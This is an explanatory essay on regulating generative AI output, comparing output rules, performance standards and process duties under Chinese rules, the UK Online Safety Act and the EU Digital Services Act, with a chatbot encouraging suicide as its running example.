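# Process duties and output rules in the regulation of generative AI

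## Two ways to regulate what a model produces

Lawmakers have two main ways to limit harm from the text, images, sound and video that generative AI models produce. An output rule forbids or requires particular content, and a company breaches it when its system produces forbidden content or leaves out required content. A process duty requires the company to assess the risks of its service and run suitable systems to reduce them. Some regimes also use a performance standard, which sets a measurable result, such as a maximum share of bad answers, and lets the company choose how to achieve it.

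Process duties and output rules are easier to compare when applied to the same harm. Suppose a chatbot encourages a user who is thinking about suicide to go ahead.

### One harm, three rules

China has an output rule for this case. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other state bodies published measures on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), and the measures took effect on 15 July. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists, among the banned practices, generating content that "encourages, glorifies, or implies self-harm or suicide". A single such answer is a breach, however many harmless answers the service gives. The wording also covers much more than this case. In English translation, at least, a literal reading of "implies" would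 include a plot summary of *Romeo and Juliet*.

China also has a performance standard. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in effect since 1 November 2025, calls for at least 90 percent of a sample of a model's outputs to contain none of 31 listed risks. Suicide is not listed separately; the closest listed risk is endangering another person's physical or mental health. Testers draw on a bank of at least 2,000 questions, of which at least 20 must concern that risk. If a tester asked a chatbot every question in a bank of the minimum size, and it answered those 20 dangerously and the rest well, it would score 99 percent and pass. The threshold may be so lenient because it applies to the model's raw output, before any filtering by the finished service. A standard aimed at suicide would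 need a separate limit based only on relevant answers, such as at most one dangerous answer in every 1,000 given to users who mention suicidal thoughts.

A process duty governs the work a company does to prevent forbidden outputs. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examined four regulatory systems, including UK platform regulation and data protection law, and found that all of them call for roughly the same four stages of work: identify the risks, put safeguards in place, monitor for failure, then improve the safeguards and correct what went wrong. A safeguard is anything that makes a forbidden output less likely, such as training a model to refuse or filtering its answers. In the suicide case, the company would have to find out how people in distress use its chatbot, build safeguards for them, watch complaints and conversation records, and change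 the system when it finds a failure. The company breaches the duty if it skips this work or does it badly, even if no user has come to harm, but a bad answer getting through is not in itself a breach.

Suppose a careful company has done all of this, and about 1 in 10,000 of its chatbot's answers to users in crisis still encourages suicide. Suppose also that a careless company has done none of it but has been lucky so far.

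| Rule | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Output rule: no answer may encourage suicide | In breach from the first such answer | Not in breach yet |
| Performance standard: at most 1 in 1,000 answers to users in crisis may encourage suicide | Not in breach | Unknown until somebody tests the chatbot |
| Process duty: assess the risk and take reasonable steps to reduce it | Not in breach | In breach already |

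If the careful company's chatbot gives a million answers a month to users in crisis, about a hundred of them encourage suicide, and the company may still satisfy both the performance standard and the process duty. It violates the output rule, but the careless company does not violate that rule until its own chatbot gives such an answer.

Actual regimes combine process duties and output rules. A December 2025 draft of the Chinese measures, analysed in Carnegie Endowment (2026), required developers to prepare template responses that comfort users in distress and encourage them to seek professional help. The draft therefore regulated both the developer's conduct in preparing the templates and the output that users would read.

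### What a rule is about, and how strict it is

Whether a rule governs content or conduct is a separate choice from how strict it is, although people often use "output rule" to imply harshness and "process duty" to imply leniency. Under strict liability, a company is liable for a breach regardless of the care it took, while under care-based liability it is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care.

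The Chinese ban, as Economic Information Daily reports it, is a strict rule about content because it has no exception for a provider that tried hard to prevent the answer. A legislature could forbid the same words but excuse any company that had taken sensible precautions, which would make the rule care-based but still about content. Rules about conduct can also be strict or care-based. A law that requires a risk assessment by 1 March can be strict, so that a company that files on 2 March is in breach however good its reasons.

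The usual process duty, though, is care-based, and much of its vocabulary comes from British health and safety law. *Online harm reduction* (Woods and Perrin, 2019) used that law as the model for regulating social media. Lorna Woods is a professor of internet law at the University of Essex, and William Perrin is a former government official who helped create Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. Their draft would require a company to keep users free from harm "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under the phrase's settled meaning in health and safety law, an employer may leave out a precaution if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and does not breach the duty by failing to guard against a danger that nobody knew about.

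Reed and colleagues note that the law already judges responsibility for agents and faulty machines by what the owner could foresee and what precautions the owner took. They warn that this test may become unworkable as AI systems act with more autonomy, because their users can neither predict nor fully control them. This problem seems less serious in the suicide case. Nobody can foresee the exact sentence a chatbot will write to a desperate person, but a duty of care requires only that the general danger be foreseeable, and that danger is well known.

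Care-based duties can apply to the finished product as well as the paperwork. In *Safety by Design*, an explainer on the UK's Online Safety Act, Woods concludes that the law's aim of services that are "safe by design" covers both the process and the end product. On that reading, a company with flawless risk assessments would still be answerable for a dangerous design.

### Why the same request can give different answers

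A language model writes by repeated draws from a lottery. Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a score $z_i$ to every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure until the answer is complete. After the words "I think you should", a model might give "talk" a probability of 0.9, "call" 0.05, and share the remainder among thousands of other tokens. The draw usually yields "talk", but when it yields something else, every later draw builds on that less likely beginning. Raising the temperature $T$ makes the probabilities more even, while a value near zero makes the software pick the most likely token almost every time. Many image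 generators instead start with random noise and remove it in steps, so their pictures vary with the starting noise.

The exponential in the formula is never zero, so training can make a terrible sentence very unlikely but not impossible. Some systems discard the least likely tokens before drawing one, and a developer can set the temperature to zero, but a user who words the request slightly differently may still get a different answer.

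Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. They took 30 questions about suicide, which 13 clinicians had graded by the risk of answering them directly, and put each one to five companies' models 100 times through the consumer website and 100 times through the programming interface (API) that outside developers use to build their own products. Across the 30,000 responses, they counted how often the models answered directly, meaning that they gave specific information on the question instead of refusing or deflecting. For the questions in the highest risk class, the models did so in 4.6 percent of runs on the websites and in 24.8 percent through the API, where the researchers had added no instructions or filters. A direct answer does not necessarily encourage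 suicide, and for the lowest-risk questions, such as a request for advice on coping with suicidal thoughts, it is the better response. The form of the result is relevant to the law. Cantor and colleagues use the 100 runs to estimate the probability of a direct answer for each combination of question, model and route of access.

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, put the same 30 questions to several of OpenAI's models. Most of the team work for a company that sells a competing mental health chatbot, so their comparison with their own product deserves some caution, but the figures for a single model are still informative. Across the six highest-risk questions, GPT-5.2 gave a direct answer in an average of 0.17 percent of runs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.1, gave a direct answer to one of those questions in 81 percent of runs and withheld it in the rest, so an inspector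 who asked it that question only once could have either passed or failed the model. The useful measure is therefore a failure rate, the share of outputs, in a stated set of requests, that break a stated rule.

### Outputs without a practical limit

Testing every possible answer is out of the question. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible texts exactly 100 tokens long, about the length of a short paragraph, is

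$$100{,}000^{100} = (10^5)^{100} = 10^{500}.$$

Suppose a model can produce $10^{500}$ different texts of a given length. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only one in $10^{400}$ made sense, $10^{100}$ sensible ones would remain, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. The outputs are "unbounded" in the sense that no company or regulator can list them, let alone check them in advance, although their number is finite for any fixed length.

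A social media platform stores its posts, so moderators can search for one that encourages suicide, count its copies and views, and delete it, and software can block exact copies from being uploaded again. A chatbot's harmful answer appears in one conversation, often with one reader. The company may well keep a record of it, so past answers can be as countable as posts, but deleting the record doesn't change the probability of another such answer. To lower that probability, the company has to change the model or the safeguards around it.

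### Where the process approach came from

Platforms are also hard to regulate. The process approach to online harm grew out of a conviction that judging posts one at a time fails even on platforms.

Woods and Perrin developed their proposal in 2018 and 2019 with the charity Carnegie UK Trust. They thought it was fruitless to continue the long dispute over whether a social network is a publisher or a mere carrier of other people's words. They compared the network to a public place that a company owns, like a bar or a theme park. No statute could list everything that can happen in a bar, so British law requires whoever runs such a place to take reasonable care of the people in it. Woods and Perrin thought broadcasting law, which examines individual items, would be hard to apply to the volume of social media.

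The proposed regulator would follow a cycle modelled on pollution control. Each company would measure harmful material by sampling, publish a plan to reduce it, carry out the plan and measure again. If the harm had not fallen, the company would have to write a new plan, and the regulator might decide that it was failing in its duty. The scheme therefore requires more than paperwork, but it is not a performance standard because no fixed limit separates compliance from breach. Individuals could not complain to the regulator or sue for breach of the duty; only designated bodies could bring a "super-complaint". The family of someone whose suicide a chatbot had encouraged would have to rely on other law, which the proposal left in place.

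The British government took up the central idea almost at once. In Carnegie UK Trust's *Trust Welcomes Online Harms White Paper* (8 April 2019), Woods and Perrin welcomed the government's plan for a statutory duty of care, the forerunner of the Online Safety Act.

Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar at Stanford, came to a similar view through American free-speech law. In *Governing Online Speech* (2021), she argued that enforcing any content rule at the scale of the internet is a matter of probability, so the real choices are which error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error to prefer. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), she argued that regulators picture moderators as judges who apply rules to one post after another, and therefore keep giving users more rights of appeal. Appeals correct individual mistakes but don't change the decisions that produced them, such as how a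 platform designs its automatic filters. Douek called the result "accountability theatre" and wanted the law to address those earlier decisions.

Kate Klonick, whose work Douek had placed within this misleading picture, replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023) that scholars had been describing moderation as a system for two decades. Her stronger objection is that individual decisions are parts of the system, so understanding the whole requires an accurate view of them. She also feared that choosing one over the other would undo procedural protections that users had only recently won. Her point about individual decisions also applies to chatbots. One answer that encourages suicide is little evidence of a failure rate, but it may be the first sign that a company never tested for the danger.

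Douek and the British proposal both dealt with speech that users write and a company hosts. A chatbot's answers come from a system that the company built or chose, and one change to that system can alter every later answer. This strengthens the argument for regulating the system. It also weakens the company's defence that it merely carries what others say, which supports holding it responsible for its outputs. It remains unclear which parts of each approach still work when a model can produce an unlimited range of outputs, and what evidence a regulator could demand to tell whether a company has complied.

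## How the UK and EU online safety laws regulate processes

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 and the EU's Digital Services Act are the most complete working examples of process duties for online content. Lawmakers wrote both mainly for social media, marketplaces and search engines, and it is less clear how far they apply to chatbots.

### Assessing the risk

Section 9 of the UK law, *Illegal content risk assessment duties*, applies to user-to-user services, where people can come across content that other users have posted or generated. Each provider must carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk from illegal content. The assessment must cover who the service's users are, how its algorithms spread content, the different ways people use it, and whether the provider's business model increases that risk. Before making any significant change to the service's design or operation,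 the provider must also assess the effects of that change.

Parliament listed more than 130 "priority" offences. Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026) groups them into 18 kinds of content, including terrorism, fraud, intimate image abuse and encouraging suicide. The company must assess each kind separately.

Ofcom recommends that companies assess the risks of their services in four steps. First, the company consults Ofcom's Risk Profiles, which link features of a service to particular crimes, and notes which of those features its service has. Second, it rates each kind of content as a negligible, low, medium or high risk, based on how likely and how severe the harm would be with existing safeguards in place. Third, it chooses and implements measures and records its choices, including any applicable measures in Ofcom's codes that it does not plan to adopt. Fourth, it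 reports the findings to whoever governs the company, monitors whether the measures work and reviews the assessment, preferably at least once a year.

The company can use a different method, but it still has to justify a separate rating for each kind of content with evidence. If the site receives 300 complaints a month about intimate pictures, an assessment that ignores them may fail the legal standard, because Ofcom treats complaints as "core" evidence, along with relevant user data and anything else useful that the company already holds. If the core evidence doesn't settle the rating, Ofcom expects "enhanced" evidence, such as product tests, data from moderation systems or an outside audit.

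Section 10 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* sets out the safety duties. A company must take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering priority illegal content and to reduce the risks identified in its risk assessment. It must also run "proportionate systems and processes designed to" minimise the time that priority illegal content stays up, and to take down any illegal content swiftly once the company knows about it. What is proportionate depends in particular on the findings of the risk assessment and on the company's size and capacity. A company that assesses its risks carelessly therefore also measures its safety duties against the wrong risks.

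These duties cover algorithms, staff policies and blocking users, as well as removing posts. Woods recounts that Lord Parkinson, the minister who took the bill through the House of Lords, told peers it was "not just a content Bill".

### Codes that count as compliance

The word "proportionate" gives an engineer little guidance, so Ofcom publishes codes of practice that recommend specific measures. Under section 49, *Relationship between duties and codes of practice*, a company counts as complying with a safety duty if it takes the measures recommended for that duty that are relevant to its service. Ofcom's *Our approach to developing Codes measures* likens the codes to a "safe harbour".

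Some measures are basic. When Ofcom (2026) opened its investigation of the social network X in January, it noted that companies should have a complaints process for illegal content that users can easily find and use. Other measures prepare companies for rare events. According to the law firm Reed Smith's tracker, *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, since 2 November 2026 certain services should have a written protocol for crises, meaning grave dangers to people in the UK that come with a surge of illegal or harmful posts. Ofcom expects these companies to set up a temporary response team when a crisis begins and to write an analysis afterwards, which Ofcom can formally request.

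Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) recommends hash matching for intimate images as one of a series of additional safety measures. The recommendation took effect on 30 September. A service computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each image and compares it with a database of hashes of known abusive images. Ofcom suggests using a database such as StopNCII. Cryptographic matching finds only identical files, while perceptual matching also finds altered copies but sometimes flags innocent images.

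The measure, set out in Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), deals with such errors in some detail. If nobody had confirmed that an image was abusive when its hash entered the database, the company should normally review the first match before treating later ones as reliable. Human moderators should check an appropriate share of all matches. The company should also balance two quantities:

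$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{abusive images flagged}}{\text{all images flagged}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{abusive images flagged}}{\text{all abusive images}}.$$

Suppose users upload 1,000 copies of known abusive images. A loose hash-matching setting might catch 950 of them but also flag 400 lawful pictures, which gives a recall of 95 percent and a precision of 70 percent. A stricter setting might catch 800 and flag only 20 lawful pictures, for a recall of 80 percent and a precision of 98 percent. Ofcom does not say which setting is right. The company has to consider its level of risk, the share of flagged images that are false alarms and how well it catches those mistakes. It should record its reasoning and review the balance at least every six months. This is still a process duty because Ofcom has set no minimum score. It also leaves a gap for generative AI, because a newly made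 fake has no matching hash until somebody identifies it and adds it to a database.

The measure applies to a service at high risk of intimate image abuse if it specialises in pornography, stores or shares files, or has more than 700,000 monthly UK users. It applies to a service at medium risk only if the service has more than 7 million monthly UK users, which is Ofcom's definition of a large service. The imaginary photo site has 900,000 users, so the hash-matching measure applies if the site rates its risk as high, but not if it rates it as medium.

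The safe harbour doesn't extend to the rating, so this is not an easy way out. Section 49 lists the duties that a company can satisfy by following a code, and the risk assessment duty in section 9 is not among them. Ofcom can challenge the rating itself, and its first two investigations of compliance with this measure, opened in October, also cover the risk assessments.

In *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, Murray (2026) told Parliament on 16 November that Ofcom also wanted certain services to look for child sexual abuse images that nobody had previously identified, and to ban users who share such material. If neither House objects within 40 days, Ofcom can issue the measures, which take effect 21 days later. DCMS's press release *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) announced "new laws" that would "force" pornography sites to use hash matching, but the measures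 are formally recommendations. A company may choose another method, but it then loses the safe harbour and has to satisfy Ofcom that its alternative meets the duty, so most companies will probably treat the recommendations much like orders.

Under the safe harbour, a company can identify a danger in its assessment that no code measure addresses, leave it alone and still count as complying with its safety duty, provided it adopts every relevant measure in the code. Ofcom's guidance encourages companies to consider additional measures, but section 49 does not require them for compliance. This is hard to reconcile with Woods's view that the Act covers the safety of the finished product as well as the process behind it.

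### Why one illegal post is not itself a breach

Suppose a man posts an intimate photograph of his former partner on a photo-sharing site, and a moderator removes it within an hour of her reporting it. The man has probably committed a crime, but the company has not breached section 10 of the UK's Online Safety Act merely because the picture appeared. Section 10 requires the company to run proportionate systems designed to prevent and remove such content.

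If the report goes unread for three weeks because the company employs one moderator for 900,000 users, the photograph becomes evidence of a breach, but the breach is the inadequate staffing. Ofcom described its role in the same way in its January statement, saying "we do not tell platforms which specific posts or accounts to take down". Platforms decide whether content is illegal, and Ofcom judges whether they have taken appropriate steps.

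Parliament has since moved closer to a rule about individual items. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) reports that the Crime and Policing Act introduces a 48-hour deadline for taking down intimate images, with personal criminal liability for those who fail to comply. However, the ministers' amendment in the House of Lords, printed in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, still framed the duty in terms of proportionate systems and processes "designed to take down" reported images and copies of them. Ofcom can check removals against the deadline, but under that wording one late removal would not automatically prove that the system was inadequate.

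### Systemic risk in the Digital Services Act

The EU reserves its most demanding process duties for very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly EU users that the European Commission has designated. Under Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, they must assess their "systemic risks" every year. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right*, set out the four groups:

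- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, which include freedom of expression;
- harm to elections, civic discourse and public security;
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health and people's well-being.

This list covers much more than crime. A false rumour about a vaccine may be legal, but a platform whose recommendation system sends it to millions of people must still consider the effect on public health. The assessment must cover recommendation and other algorithms, moderation, advertising, enforcement of the platform's terms, and the platform's use of data.

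Article 35 then requires the company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it finds. The article lists possible areas for action, such as feature design or algorithm testing, and the company decides what to do in each.

A platform must also carry out an assessment before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. The UK sets a lower threshold, requiring an assessment for any significant change. Under Article 42, the platform must send the Commission its assessment report and a list of its mitigation measures without undue delay. It can publish them much later, up to three months after it receives the audit report, and can remove confidential information first. In the UK, only certain categories of service have to publish a summary of their assessment or send Ofcom the full record without being asked.

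### What the auditor tests

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires each very large platform to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the platform has complied with its duties under the Act and with any commitments it has made under EU codes of conduct. Firms such as KPMG, EY and Deloitte do much of this work. To limit conflicts of interest, the Act restricts the other services an auditor can sell to the platform and forbids fees that depend on the result.

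A separate law, Delegated Regulation 2024/436, sets out how the audit must be done. For the risk assessment, the auditor must examine how the platform chose its information, whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected, and whether it considered differences between regions and languages. The auditor must also judge whether the mitigation measures are reasonable, proportionate and effective. Besides reading the platform's documents, the auditor examines internal controls, analyses data and carries out tests, which the regulation defines as "measurements, experiments or other checks, including checks of algorithmic systems". For example, an auditor could open accounts posing as 14-year-olds and record what the platform recommends to them.

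Sekwenz and colleagues distinguish samples of posts drawn before moderation from samples drawn after it. Suppose users upload 10,000 posts, of which 100 are illegal, and moderators remove 90 of the illegal ones. About 1 percent of the posts in a sample drawn before moderation would be illegal, against 0.1 percent in a sample drawn afterwards. An auditor who saw only the later sample could not tell whether moderators had removed most of the illegal posts or users had uploaded few. A random sample of 500 of the remaining posts would also have about a 60 percent chance of including none of the ten illegal ones. Auditors call the risk of missing a problem detection risk, and the regulation requires them to minimise it and to justify the size of their samples.

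The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty and then an overall audit opinion. Both need a "reasonable level of assurance", which is high but short of certainty.

| Result | For a single duty | For the audit as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The platform complied | Every conclusion was positive |
| Positive with comments | The platform complied, but the auditor remarks on its benchmarks or suggests improvements that do not alter the conclusion | At least one conclusion came with comments, and none was negative |
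| Negative | The platform did not comply | At least one conclusion was negative |

A platform that meets thirty duties and fails one receives a negative audit opinion, so the conclusions on individual duties are more informative than the overall opinion. The platform then has one month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't and what it will do instead. A negative opinion is not a penalty, because only the Commission can decide that a very large platform has broken the systemic risk rules and fine it.

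The platform tells the auditor which benchmarks (see the table) it used to judge its own compliance. The auditor can criticise them, but the Act sets no acceptable failure rates to use instead. Sekwenz and colleagues want audits to be based on samples of actual content, chosen to suit each risk and analysed against the law. That would tie the auditor's judgement more closely to what users see.

### Detailed measures or an outside auditor

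Under Ofcom's code, the photo site should review its hash-matching settings every six months. Article 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act has nothing so specific for very large platforms. The EU has codes of conduct, and the Commission can issue guidelines, but under the Act's recitals, following a code of conduct does not by itself create a presumption of compliance.

Ofcom's approach gives companies certainty and makes many failures easy to spot, because it is simple to check whether a service has, for example, a crisis protocol. But the approach is slow to address new dangers. Ofcom has to consult, draft and wait for Parliament before a new measure takes effect, and until then companies can rely on the existing code. The EU duty applies to a new danger as soon as a diligent platform should have noticed it. But the EU relies heavily on the judgement of auditors whom the platforms choose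 and pay, and two platforms may measure the same risk in ways that can't be compared. The UK has no routine yearly audit, although Ofcom can require a report from an outside expert.

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The £18 million limit applies to any company with qualifying worldwide revenue below £180 million, so a small firm could in theory be fined more than its annual revenue. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it. Under Article 74 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

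### The output rules inside the process duties

Both laws depend on rules about particular content, because a company cannot assess the risk of illegal content, or build a system to remove it, until it knows what is illegal.

In the UK, content is illegal if it "amounts to" a relevant offence. For intimate images in England and Wales, the offence is in section 66B of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which forbids sharing such an image without the consent of the person shown. This output rule binds the user who posts the image. The Online Safety Act bases a process duty for the platform on this rule.

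The legal definition can be difficult to apply. For example, the legality of a photograph may depend on whether the woman in it agreed to its publication, which a moderator can't tell from the image. Under section 192 of the Online Safety Act, a company should therefore treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that every element of the offence is present, including the poster's state of mind, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence would succeed.

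The EU definition of illegal content is broader and less uniform. It covers any information that breaks EU law or the law of a member state, whether or not that law is criminal, so a post denying the Holocaust is illegal content in Germany but not in every EU country. The Digital Services Act also keeps some rules about individual items. A hosting service can lose its immunity from liability for a user's illegal post if it knows about the post and fails to act quickly, and national courts and authorities can order a platform to act against a specific item.

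When the duties extend to lawful content, as with the EU's rules on risks to civic discourse, the law does not define harm, so the company has to decide what counts. This makes the duty more flexible but vaguer.

### Do vague duties lead to the removal of lawful speech?

Critics of the Online Safety Act feared that companies would delete too much to protect themselves. While the bill was before Parliament, people questioned whether its definition of harmful material was too broad and whether its removal duties could lead to censorship, according to *The Safety Net Illegal Harms* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Bristows.

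The incentive is easy to write down. Let $p$ be the probability that a post is illegal, $L$ the cost to the company of leaving an illegal post up, and $R$ the cost of removing a lawful one. A company that cares only about these costs removes the post when

$$pL>(1-p)R,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{R}{L+R}.$$

If leaving an illegal post up costs a company nine times as much as removing a lawful one, the company deletes any post with more than a 10 percent chance of being illegal. Nearly nine in ten of the posts just above that threshold are lawful.

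Defenders of process duties can reply that these make $L$ smaller than a strict output rule would. If every illegal post were a breach, a company would risk a breach each time it left up a doubtful post, whereas under a process duty a company with a sound system can make some mistakes without being in breach. The UK codes also reduce the vagueness, since a company that follows them gains no extra legal protection under its safety duties by deleting more.

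Both laws also include measures intended to raise $R$. UK companies must have particular regard to freedom of expression, and the human checks in the hash-matching measure are partly meant to protect it. In the EU, users can demand reasons for a removal and appeal against it. Freedom of expression is also one of the rights in Article 34, so mass deletion of lawful posts is a systemic risk that the platform must assess and reduce.

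This reply is persuasive when the alternative is a strict output rule, but weaker when the alternative is no duty at all, because even a forgiving duty gives companies more reason to remove illegal posts. The safeguards are also uneven. A regulator can count a backlog of illegal posts but may never learn of a wrongly deleted post unless its author complains. Under section 49, a UK company that adopts the code's free-speech safeguards counts as having met its free-speech duty, however many lawful posts it then deletes.

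According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Ofcom recognised that moderators might make more errors under its crisis measures, but judged the measures proportionate to the danger to the public. The risk to lawful speech is probably smallest when software matches copies of an image that someone has already confirmed as abusive. It is greater when a tired moderator must quickly decide whether an angry post during a riot is a threat, a joke or a report of what someone else said.

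## How process duties have been extended to generative models

The Online Safety Act and the Digital Services Act impose duties on particular kinds of service, and neither law has a category for chatbots. The UK government is preparing to amend its Act, while the European Commission has classified the best-known chatbot as a search engine under the existing law. The EU and California have placed separate duties on the companies that build the most powerful models.

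### Which chatbots the UK law covers

Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) explained three ways a chatbot can come under the Online Safety Act. The letter followed the death of an American teenager who had developed a relationship with a chatbot. Users of a chatbot platform had also made bots that imitated real people, including dead children.

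A chatbot is a user-to-user service if users can share its output with one another. This includes group chats in which several people talk to one bot, and sites where people build chatbots for others to use. A chatbot that can search more than one website or database is a search service. If a chatbot can generate pornographic images, video or audio, its provider must use highly effective age checks to prevent children from accessing them.

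Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) confirmed that a chatbot with none of these features is outside the Act. The pornography test imposes fewer duties than the other two. The provider of a standalone chatbot that generates pornography has to check users' ages but does not have to assess the risk of illegal content, because that duty applies only to user-to-user and search services.

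The boundary therefore depends on a product's features, which may have little to do with its danger. If a chatbot that encourages suicide can search the web, its provider must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. If the provider removes the search function and the share button, that duty no longer applies, even though the model may write the same sentence. The boundary has already affected enforcement. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, reports that Ofcom decided in February not to investigate xAI over its standalone Grok app, but continued to investigate X.

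The Online Safety Act may cover a service without covering its chatbot's answers. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* questions whether the output of a chatbot that the provider controls is regulated content. Part of the difficulty is that the Act defines illegal content by reference to criminal offences, many of which require intent. A chatbot has no intent in law, so section 192 directs companies to consider the person who may be assumed to control it. That works if a user has built a bot to urge strangers to kill themselves. But if the company runs the bot, it has to ask whether the company itself intended to encourage suicide, and it almost certainly didn't. On a strict reading, the message might then not be illegal content, even if it was dangerous.

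### The UK's attempt to close the gap

Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act by regulation. The power has been in force since 29 April. It applies to any internet service that can generate content with AI, however little of its content is AI-generated.

Ministers can give these services the same risk assessment and safety duties that platforms and search engines have, or similar ones. They can set size thresholds, exempt some kinds of service and include foreign services with links to the UK. Some platform duties apply only to priority illegal content, but ministers can extend the equivalent duties for AI services to all illegal content. They can also change the Act's definitions as they apply to AI-generated content, including its provisions on bots, which would let them fix the problem of intent.

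The power can be used only to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. The second purpose can cover lawful outputs, such as polite emails about overdue invoices that a fraudster asks a chatbot to write in bulk. Neither purpose covers a chatbot that lawfully feeds a user's delusions or makes a lonely person dependent on it. Osborne Clarke notes that ministers can also restrict children's access to particular services or features under the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, and that a consultation which closed in May asked about minimum ages and time limits for chatbots.

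Parliament could have written the duties into the Act itself, and some peers wanted criminal offences instead. In a *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), the Home Office and two other departments explained why the government took a power to make regulations. They argued that the duties need tailoring because chatbots work differently from social media and search engines, and that evidence about which measures would be effective was not yet available. This is a reasonable argument for waiting, but Parliament therefore granted the power before anyone had settled what the duties should be. Both Houses must approve the regulations before they take effect.

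On 8 December, the government opened its consultation on using the power. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), the consultation covers chatbots, image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf. The government is seeking views on which services the law should cover and what they should have to do. Its basic proposal is to give providers the same kind of process duty that platforms already have for illegal content. Ofcom could investigate providers and fine them up to the same maximum as platforms.

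The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to lay regulations before Parliament later that year. The Crime and Policing Act requires a progress report by 31 December 2026 unless ministers have laid draft regulations by then, so Parliament should receive a report before the regulations. Standalone chatbots will remain outside the illegal content duties until well into 2027 at the earliest.

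### ChatGPT as a search engine

The EU brought ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act without new legislation. The European Commission designated it a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the Act's duties on systemic risk.

Under Article 3(j) of the Digital Services Act, a search engine must be able to search "in principle, all websites" and can return its results "in any format". OpenAI reported about 159 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold. It was less clear whether a program that writes its own answers is a search engine. According to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, the Commission concluded that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service", a generative AI system that functions as a search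 engine because it can search the web in response to users' prompts.

Scholars had already made arguments that support this reasoning. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) point out in *Between search and platform* that the definition concerns what a service does for its users, and that a written summary with links is one format a result can take. Some websites block ChatGPT, but Google doesn't index everything either. Lorente and Gardhouse also cite recital 119 of the EU's AI Act, which states that a chatbot can be a search engine if it searches the web and combines what it finds into a single answer. Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi add in *Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the Commission had already taken a "functional approach" to another definition when it fined X €120 million in December 2025.

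These arguments are strong when ChatGPT searches, which it does for 46 percent of queries according to an estimate cited by Lorente and Gardhouse. They argue that the service is still a kind of search engine for the other queries, because training compresses much of the internet into the model, which then retrieves information from its parameters much as a search engine retrieves it from an index. This argument is much less convincing, because a model answering from its parameters does not search any website, and by the same logic a printed encyclopaedia would be close to a search engine. Both articles also argue from the similarity or seriousness of the risks, but the definition in Article 3(j) does not mention risk.

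Joan Barata, a specialist in freedom of expression, argued the opposite in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*. He thought only some of ChatGPT's features were strictly search, and wanted to distinguish tools that assist a search from those that deliver elaborate answers, even when those answers began with a search.

The designation leaves this dispute partly open. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated because of its social network and not its private messaging. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU's move* also treats as open whether the Commission will apply the law to the search features alone or to the whole service.

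The suicide case shows why it matters whether the duties cover only search. A user may confide in ChatGPT without triggering a web search, and if the duties cover only search, OpenAI could leave that conversation out of its risk assessment. But Article 34 requires a designated company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a related system. That seems the better reading, though a court could disagree, because the same model writes answers with and without search in the same window, and harm to mental well-being is one of the listed risks.

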